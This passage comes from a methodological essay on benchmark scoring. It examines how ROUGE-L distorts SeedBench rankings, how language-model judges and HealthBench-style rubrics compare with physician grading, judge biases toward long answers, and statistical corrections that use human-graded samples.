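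Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores suggest more strongly that the form of the answer matters. With a passage to read, it gets 97.35 on multiple choice but only 7.37 on filling in blanks, where the older Gemini 1.5 Pro gets 86.75. A model that chooses the right option almost every time can presumably also find a missing word in the passage. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have written whole sentences or explanations where the reference has a word or two. Answers 26 times as long as the reference would be enough to explain the low score.

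The wording of the reference answers could also favour some models. Ying and colleagues prompted a language model to generate questions, and people then checked their quality. If a model also drafted the reference answers, other models that write like it would share more words with those answers, regardless of how much they know about breeding.

### Checking the benchmark's conclusions

Ying and colleagues concluded that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do worse on SeedBench. That conclusion depends heavily on ROUGE-L, as they partly acknowledge. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scores 6.0 points lower than GPT-4o mini overall. It scores 11.6 points lower on the tasks scored with ROUGE-L, but 0.7 points higher on the closed tasks.

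The result for QwQ-32B, the other reasoning model, is less clear. It trails Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from the same developer, by 19.2 points overall, and ROUGE-L accounts for 82% of that gap. But QwQ also trails by 7.8 points on the closed tasks. This deficit comes entirely from the two tasks with several right options. On the three tasks scored by plain accuracy, QwQ averages slightly higher, at 81.2 against 79.9. So the benchmark gives little reason to think that reasoning models know less about breeding, though QwQ may be worse at listing every right option in the required form.

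The conclusion that size alone doesn't guarantee better performance also looks weaker after the split:

| Model | Closed tasks | ROUGE-L tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 54.85 | 31.75 | 42.25 |
| Qwen2-7B | 78.15 | 36.90 | 55.65 |
| Qwen2-57B | 81.34 | 50.05 | 64.27 |
| Qwen2-72B | 83.76 | 44.85 | 62.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.44 | 41.84 | 58.47 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.10 | 45.08 | 61.45 |
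| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.10 | 44.01 | 61.77 |

On the closed tasks, the score rises with size at every step in both families. With no example in the prompt, Qwen2-57B beats Qwen2-72B overall, but only because of its ROUGE-L scores. With one example, Qwen2-72B's summary score rises from 31.08 to 54.36, and it beats Qwen2-57B both on the ROUGE-L tasks (53.9 against 51.4) and overall (67.80 against 64.82). One example can't have taught Qwen2-72B much about plant breeding, so the gain could easily come from seeing how long a summary should be.

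Ying and colleagues give Qwen2.5-7B as their example of a small model beating a large one. It scores 53.06 on one breeding topic, compared with 53.05 for Qwen2.5-72B, but the larger model leads on the other nine topics.

The two PLLaMa models, which were trained on plant-science texts, score poorly even without ROUGE-L. On the closed tasks, the 13-billion-parameter version averages 42.4 and the 7-billion version 17.6, the lowest averages of the 26 models. But accuracy can also penalise a model for the form of its answers. The smaller PLLaMa gets 6.5% on multiple choice, while random guessing would give 25% with four options or 10% with ten. It probably often failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read, so its score is a poor measure of its plant-science knowledge.

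### Which order is right?

Nobody graded the written answers for correctness, so the published scores can't show whether Claude or GPT-4o mini is better at plant breeding, only that the two kinds of score disagree. GPT-4o mini's long answers may be better. But a summary should keep to the expected length, and a breeder who asks for the key facts may not want a page of background. Multiple-choice questions can't test whether a model keeps its answers to a suitable length.

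Ying and colleagues computed BERTScore for five of the six ROUGE-L tasks, and it correlated with ROUGE-L at 0.58 to 0.79. As in the CareQA study, this agreement adds little independent evidence. BERTScore also can't help with Claude, whose BERTScores look wrong. They average about 48 and are the lowest of all 26 models on all five tasks. On filling in blanks with a passage, Claude and GPT-4 have nearly the same ROUGE-L (85.97 and 87.86) but BERTScores of 43.28 and 96.02. Answers that share most of their words with the references shouldn't get a BERTScore as low as Claude's.

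A likely explanation is a fault in the data, such as stray formatting around Claude's answers or answers paired with the wrong references. If the fault affected only the BERTScore calculation, it did not change the published ranking. If it also affected the ROUGE-L scores for the long answers, Claude's tenth place could be partly due to a software error. Someone would have to check the raw answers to find out.

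### Reporting that reveals a reversal

The easiest safeguard is to report each kind of score in its own column. *AgriGPT* (2025), which introduces an agricultural benchmark with 13 task types, lists BLEU, METEOR, three versions of ROUGE and a language-model judge's score separately. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They recommend measuring the components of an ability separately, but add that combining several measures of the same thing can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

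Researchers who want a single ranking can recompute it with different weights, as in the table of first places above. This takes minutes and needs no new answers from the models. *LivingArena* (2026), a benchmark in which models question each other, varies the weight of asking against answering from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 ranks first at every weight tried, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview ranks second when only answering counts and fifth at all the other weights. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far models change their manner of writing when a prompt asks for it, found the same four models on top under every composite rule it tried. But the order of the top three depended on the weights, as the paper states.

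Another quick test is to drop one component at a time. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 models on financial tasks by the mean of nine metrics. Leaving out any one metric hardly changed the ranking (Kendall's $\tau$ of at least 0.974), and the same three models stayed on top. SeedBench's ranking is more fragile. GPT-4 moves ahead of DeepSeek-V3 if you leave out any one of three tasks that don't include a passage: multiple choice, questions with several right options, or filling in blanks.

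These tests show how much a ranking depends on the overlap score, but not whether that score measures anything useful. Comparing the score with a random floor, the score that shuffled answers get, helps check this. In the Reddit study, Krishnappa and colleagues found BLEU-1 scores (BLEU on single words) of 21.1 to 22.6% for real answers and 16.6% for shuffled ones, so most of the score came from words that unrelated answers also share. Shuffling reuses the same answers, so it keeps their lengths unchanged and takes almost no extra work. On SeedBench, it would also have revealed the BERTScore problem immediately if Claude's 48 was no higher than the score for random pairs.

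Benchmarks should also publish the lengths of answers and references. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) sorted answers into five equal groups by length and found that ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to fall as answers got longer. A similar breakdown for SeedBench would show whether Claude still trails GPT-4o mini when their answers are about the same length.

Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Error bars on the half-point gap between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 might have shown that the data are insufficient to tell which model comes first at any weight near the published one.

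#### Grading a sample by hand

To find out which order is right, people have to grade some of the answers. They don't need to grade all of them. Prediction-powered inference corrects an automatic score with a small human-graded sample. If $\hat Y_i$ is the automatic score of answer $i$ and $Y_i$ the human grade, with $N$ answers in all and $n$ graded ones, the corrected average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat Y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left(Y_j - \hat Y_j\right),$$

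and an approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\hat Y}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\hat Y - Y}}{n}}.$$

The second term in the average estimates the metric's bias and removes it. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) applies this method to a program that extracts models' answers from their replies, and corrects for bias separately for each task, model and setup. Rankings need a separate correction for each model because the bias differs between models.

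On SeedBench's four long-answer tasks, ROUGE-L averages 0.36 for Claude and 0.53 for GPT-4o mini. Suppose plant breeders graded 100 of each model's answers from 0 to 1, without seeing which model wrote them. If Claude's 100 answers averaged 0.75 from the breeders and 0.37 on ROUGE-L, we would add the difference, 0.38, to its overall 0.36 to get a corrected score of 0.74. If GPT-4o mini's 100 answers averaged 0.70 from the breeders and 0.52 on ROUGE-L, its corrected score would be 0.53 + 0.18 = 0.71. Claude would then lead by 0.03, but not reliably. If the differences between grades and ROUGE-L had a standard deviation of 0.4, each corrected score would have a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the lead.

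A weak metric saves the graders almost no work. If the standard deviation is 0.45 for grades and 0.15 for ROUGE-L scores, and the two correlate at only 0.2, the differences between them vary about as much as the grades themselves. The average of the grades alone would then be about as precise as the corrected average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) compares metrics by how narrow an interval each gives for the difference between two systems, and whether that interval contains the true difference as often as it should. For two models as close as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4, graders should mark both models' answers to the same questions, so that a few hard questions don't count against only one of them.

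## Do language-model judges and rubrics measure correctness better?

Language-model judges usually agree with human graders more closely than overlap scores do, provided they have a reference answer or a detailed rubric to grade against. But some of their errors depend on which model wrote the answer, so a judge can rank two models in the wrong order, as ROUGE can when the models' answers differ in length.

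### Grading against a reference answer

A judge can grade an answer much as a teacher does with an answer key:

1. A program puts the question, the reference answer and the model's answer into a prompt, with instructions on what counts as a match.
2. The judge replies with a verdict, such as 1 for equivalent and 0 for not equivalent.
3. The program averages the verdicts over all questions.

When judges give yes-or-no verdicts, the average is an accuracy, in the same units as a multiple-choice score. That removes one objection to a composite score, but it doesn't settle how much weight each part should get.

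A judge's strictness depends on its instructions. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026), a study of French medical questions, instructs the judge to count an answer as equivalent if it covers the essential expected information, even if the wording differs or details are added or missing. Under that rule, "Withhold the anticoagulant from day minus five" should pass despite a ROUGE-L score of 0.15, and "Stop warfarin two days before surgery" should fail despite a score of 0.83. Explanations no longer lower the score automatically, and one wrong number can be enough to fail an answer.

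### Answer matching

A judge with a reference answer can also replace multiple choice, where the options often give the answer away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, whose exam questions have ten options, compared with 10% for guessing.

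A multiple-choice question can be made open-ended by removing the options and keeping the right one as the reference answer. The model under test answers in its own words, and a second model decides whether that answer matches the reference. Many questions don't work in this form because they make no sense without the options or have several right answers. Filtering those out removed more than half of the questions and raised the share of science and mathematics questions.

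Chandak and colleagues first tested the method on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers exactly. They measured agreement with Scott's $\pi$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

| How the answers were graded | Scott's $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice version of the same problems | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters), with reference answer | 0.97 |
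| DeepSeek-V3, with reference answer | 0.98 |

The reference answer mattered far more than the size of the judge.

People graded four models' answers on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Recent language-model judges that were given a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. Strong judges without a reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of their errors were marking wrong answers as correct.

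The human graders also worked from the reference answers, because they couldn't be experts in every subject. The result therefore shows that judges can match answers to a reference, but a wrong or narrow reference would mislead both the judge and the human grader.

In the new format, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini moved up the rankings, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Part of a model's multiple-choice accuracy may therefore reflect skill at choosing between options, which would be a problem for composite scores, where accuracy seems to be the safer half.

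Like CAP, answer matching can mark a valid answer wrong because it differs from the reference. For questions with several valid answers, Chandak and colleagues recommend listing several references or using a rubric. They didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the judge by answering vaguely or giving several answers at once.

### Rubrics

A rubric describes what a good answer must do instead of giving an example of one. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries.

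Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, describe how the scoring works. Physicians write a list of criteria for each conversation and give each one a whole number of points. Criteria for desirable content have positive points, and criteria for mistakes have negative ones. A judge then decides, one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it. If criterion $k$ has $p_k$ points, and $m_k$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise,

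$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k p_k\,m_k}{\sum_{k:\,p_k>0} p_k}.$$

An invented rubric for the warfarin question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | "Stop warfarin two days before surgery" | "Withhold the anticoagulant from day minus five" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises stopping five days before the operation | 10 | not met | met |
| Advises checking the plan with the surgical team | 5 | not met | not met |
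| Gives too short an interval | −8 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | −8/15 = −0.53 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

Rubrics assign points to the content that matters, whereas ROUGE gives every word the same weight. A true remark that no criterion mentions doesn't affect the score. Rubrics also work when a question has several valid answers, since the criterion "names three cities in Europe" accepts any three.

Rubrics take experts time to write, because most criteria fit only one question. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, with a median of 12 criteria per summary. Of all the criteria, 85% were written by physicians for one specific conversation each, and the other 15% were consensus criteria, which many conversations share.

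Dhole and Agichtein found that judges picked the better of two answers more often with question-specific rubrics than with general ones or none. General criteria often led to ties because both answers met them. The test was fairly easy, though, because the good answers came from physicians, while a model wrote the bad ones to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions.

#### How well rubric grading agrees with doctors

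HealthBench includes 60,896 physician judgements of whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' judgements, which means it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

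Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a judge gains little by always giving the more common verdict. Since 77% of the judgements are "met", a judge that chose by coin toss would score about 0.46.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports worse results for the judges. On 52 cases from the English original, its judges scored 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. Grading with a rubric is still subjective, even for experts. On the Japanese cases, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of criteria, and their total scores for the same answer differed by 0.235 on average.

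Some of that disagreement may be avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, but were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain.

HealthBench's check covers only the 34 consensus criteria, while most of the criteria behind a typical score are specific to one conversation. A rubric score also measures more than correctness. HealthBench's criteria, for example, cover accuracy, communication, completeness, awareness of context and following instructions.

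### A French test of five judges

Belmadani and colleagues tested whether language-model judges can replace a doctor in marking open-ended medical answers. Five fairly small models each answered 100 questions from a French dataset. A senior physician specialising in neurovascular medicine marked 150 of the 500 answers as equivalent to the reference. Five judges then marked the same answers. One was Phi-3.5-mini, which has only 3.8 billion parameters, and the team also trained it on doctors' marks.

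| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Pearson's $r$ with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 77.6 | 64.6 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 0.45 |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.8 | 52.2 | 72.0 | 60.5 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2 | 65.4 | 44.0 | 52.6 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.6 | 76.2 | 32.0 | 45.1 | 0.38 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, trained | 71.4 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 57.1 | 0.36 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, untrained | 47.0 | 35.9 | 98.0 | 52.6 | 0.27 |

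ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.25 with the doctor's marks, BLEU 0.17 and BERTScore 0.15. The four larger judges did clearly better, but none did well. The best judge reached an accuracy of 77.6%, compared with the 70% that rejecting every answer would have given. GPT-5.1 accepted fewer than a third of the answers that the doctor accepted.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may be due to doubtful marks by the doctor. For example, on a question about which instruments allow indirect laryngoscopy, an examination of the throat, the doctor accepted a long answer that tells the examiner to use an otoscope, an instrument for looking into ears. A second clinician marked only ten answers and agreed with the doctor on nine.

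#### The effect of the model that wrote the answers

The published precision and recall figures reveal how many of each model's 100 answers every judge accepted:

| Model that wrote the answers | Mean length (characters) | Doctor | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Next-80B | MedGemma-27B | Phi, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,620 | 37 | 22 | 33 | 38 | 65 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,853 | 35 | 10 | 26 | 29 | 48 | 46 |
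| MedGemma-4B | 1,909 | 34 | 12 | 24 | 30 | 48 | 50 |
| Llama-13B, medically fine-tuned | 121 | 29 | 9 | 7 | 20 | 26 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, medically fine-tuned | 296 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 20 | 12 |

The doctor accepted almost twice as many answers from the fine-tuned Llama as from the fine-tuned Qwen. GPT-5.1, Gemini and the trained Phi all ranked Qwen above Llama.

MedGemma-27B's F1 varied the most of any judge's, from 40.0 on the fine-tuned Qwen's answers to 66.7 on the ordinary Qwen's, although Belmadani and colleagues describe it as the more consistent judge across models. GPT-5.1's F1 varied the least, from 39.1 to 50.9, but was low throughout.

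#### Training a small judge

Before training, Phi accepted 409 of the 500 answers. The team trained it on 184 examples: 100 answers marked by a clinician, 42 mismatched answers as extra negatives and 42 paraphrased references as extra positives. They first fine-tuned it to reproduce the marks, then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for each correct verdict. They used none of the test set's questions or answers in training.

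Phi's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 54.2% after fine-tuning and to 71.4% after reinforcement learning. Both gains were statistically significant, but the improvements in F1 and in correlation with the doctor were not. The trained Phi accepted only 183 answers, which means much of what it learned was to reject answers more often. Its 71.4% accuracy is barely higher than it would get by rejecting every answer.

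Belmadani and colleagues also say in their published abstract that the training made Phi less sensitive to which model wrote the answer. The evidence for this is mixed, because the range of Phi's correlations with the doctor across the five models halved, but the range of its F1 widened from 13 points to 17.

### Long answers and a judge's own family

The French data also suggest a bias towards long answers. Three of the models averaged more than 1,600 characters per answer, and the two fine-tuned ones averaged fewer than 300. The next table gives the share of answers from each group that each judge accepted, again worked out from the published figures:

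| Judge | Accepted by the doctor, long (%) | Accepted by the doctor, short (%) | Rejected by the doctor, long (%) | Rejected by the doctor, short (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 32 | 32 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 32 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59 | 48 | 18 | 8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 80 | 52 | 39 | 15 |
| Phi, trained | 75 | 34 | 41 | 5 |

Every judge except GPT-5.1 clearly favoured the long answers, whether or not the doctor had accepted them. The trained Phi passed 41% of the long answers the doctor rejected, but only 34% of the short answers the doctor accepted. Length may not be the only cause, because the two models that gave short answers are also the two fine-tuned ones, and their answers may differ in style.

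The evidence that judges favour models from their own family is weaker. Belmadani and colleagues suspected that Qwen3-Next-80B did so because its F1 was highest on Qwen3-4B's answers. But MedGemma-27B had the same F1 on those answers, 66.67, and it accepted more answers from Qwen3-4B than from MedGemma-4B, a model from its own family. Chandak and colleagues saw no sign of self-preference when judges had a reference answer.

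Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges grade answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower and Gemma 4 31B scored it 11.5 points lower. Gemma 4 therefore underrated a model from its own family almost as much as Mistral Large did. Choosing a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison is still an easy precaution, but it wouldn't have prevented this error.

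### Errors that different judges share

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they always err on the same answers, the vote's accuracy stays at 80%.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how much judges' errors overlap. It compared three language-model judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, so one might expect it to make different errors. All five judged the same 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from nine human-labeled test sets.

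The researchers picked Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with rating scales. The three language-model judges gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did so in 94.8%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, against 47.9% expected.

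Some of these errors are debatable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several human raters, 62 were on answers that the raters themselves disagreed about. The seven sets also consist largely of essays and dialogue, where many criteria concern style. On HealthBench, the overlap is smaller but still well above chance, with the language-model judges repeating 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%.

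The median verdict of a panel of judges was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge's in any of the study's conditions. Agreement between judges from different companies is therefore weak evidence that their verdict is correct.

### Repeatability and cost

A judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. When Rao and Callison-Burch ran Luna twice on 82 items, its two verdicts matched on 71. The company behind a judge can also update the model without changing its name, and most of the judges in that study had no fixed version number. The same answers may then score differently in March and September.

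Averages can be much steadier than single verdicts. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated HealthBench's check of GPT-4.1 on a sample of 3,000 cases and got a macro F1 of 0.707, close to the original 0.709. Chandak and colleagues recommend judges with downloadable weights, which nobody can change or withdraw. Re-grading a fixed set of old answers before each new comparison would reveal a change in any judge.

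Language-model judges have also become cheap. All 5,003 verdicts cost $0.063 with Jev, about $1.80 with Luna and about $20 with Gemini. At the same average prices, grading one model on all 5,000 HealthBench conversations, with about 12 criteria each, would cost roughly $20 with Luna and $240 with Gemini. Chandak's human graders spent more than a minute on each answer, so 5,003 verdicts would take them over 80 hours.

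Answer matching can even cost less than multiple choice. Models wrote longer replies when they saw the options, because they often solved the problem first and then worked through each option. Generating this extra text cost more than running the judge.

### The case for keeping overlap scores

Overlap scores are still cheaper than any judge, and ROUGE runs in seconds on an ordinary laptop. But they now often save only a few dollars per model evaluated, so cost alone is a poor reason to prefer them.

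ROUGE has the advantage of being repeatable. With the same software, settings and references, it always gives identical answers identical scores. That makes it useful for comparing versions of one system. If a developer changes a prompt and ROUGE-L drops from 0.30 to 0.22, the answers have changed. They may have become longer, turned into refusals or lost key facts. The drop doesn't show which of these happened, but it gives the developer a reason to check the answers.

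The condition about software is important because changing the ROUGE package can change scores by more than the gap between first and second place on SeedBench, which was half a point. *CiteBench* (2022) found that replacing one package with another raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points out of 100. Only one of the two packages uses stemming by default, and they also split text differently. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) could reproduce most published ROUGE scores, but a few differed by as much as 3 points.

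Such differences do little harm when one team scores all the models with the same program, but they matter when researchers compare their own ROUGE scores with scores copied from another paper.

*References Matter* (2025) found that ROUGE rankings of summarisation systems also depend strongly on the choice of reference, and that metrics based on meaning give more stable rankings. Even a repeatable ranking can therefore result from how one writer happened to word the reference.

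Overlap scores are also independent of any judge. ROUGE is calculated from word overlap, so a judge's false medical beliefs don't affect it, and a model optimised for a judge's scores won't necessarily gain on ROUGE. The two kinds of score also tend to err in opposite directions on length, since ROUGE-L F1 penalises long answers and several of the French judges favoured them. If a model with longer answers leads on both, length probably doesn't explain its lead. If the judge and ROUGE disagree, that is a reason for people to read a sample of the answers before trusting either score.

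### Correcting a judge with a human-graded sample

A small human-graded sample can correct a judge's average. Suppose the judge passes 90% of right answers (its sensitivity, $q_1$) and rejects 80% of wrong ones (its specificity, $q_0$), so it passes the other 20% of wrong answers. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the expected share of answers that it passes is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

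Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If this judge passes 62% of a model's answers, the true accuracy is

$$\frac{0.62 + 0.80 - 1}{0.80 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.42}{0.70} = 0.60.$$

The difference is small only by coincidence. This judge overrates models with a true accuracy below 67% and underrates those above it. A model that is right 20% of the time would score 34%, and one that is right 95% of the time would score 86.5%. Gaps between models shrink to 70% of their true size, but their order stays the same as long as $q_1$ and $q_0$ do not vary between models.

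Researchers have to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from the human-graded answers, which adds uncertainty. With 1,000 answers from the model and 200 human-graded ones, half of them right, the 95% interval in this example runs from about 52% to 68%. Grading more answers by hand would narrow the interval. The formula also magnifies small errors more as its denominator, Youden's $J$, gets closer to zero.

The correction can mislead when the judge's error rates differ between models. Suppose a second model gives short answers and is right 70% of the time, but the judge passes only 70% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. It then scores 52%, ten points below the less accurate first model. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates for the first model gives 60% and 46%, which widens the gap and makes the wrong ranking look more convincing. Correcting the second model's score with the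 judge's error rates for that model gives its true accuracy, 70%.

Fiedler found this failure in real data, on biology questions where Gemma 3's true lead over Qwen 2.5 was 4.8 points. Mistral Large, the judge, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting the scores with one shared graded sample made Gemma appear 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. A refined form of prediction-powered inference, with a separate graded sample for each model, put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true value.

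In the French study, applying the trained Phi's overall error rates to the fine-tuned Llama gives a corrected accuracy of −37%, although the doctor accepted 29% of Llama's answers. Fiedler advises estimating $J$ separately for each model before sharing a sample between them, and making weaker claims when $J$ is low or differs between models.
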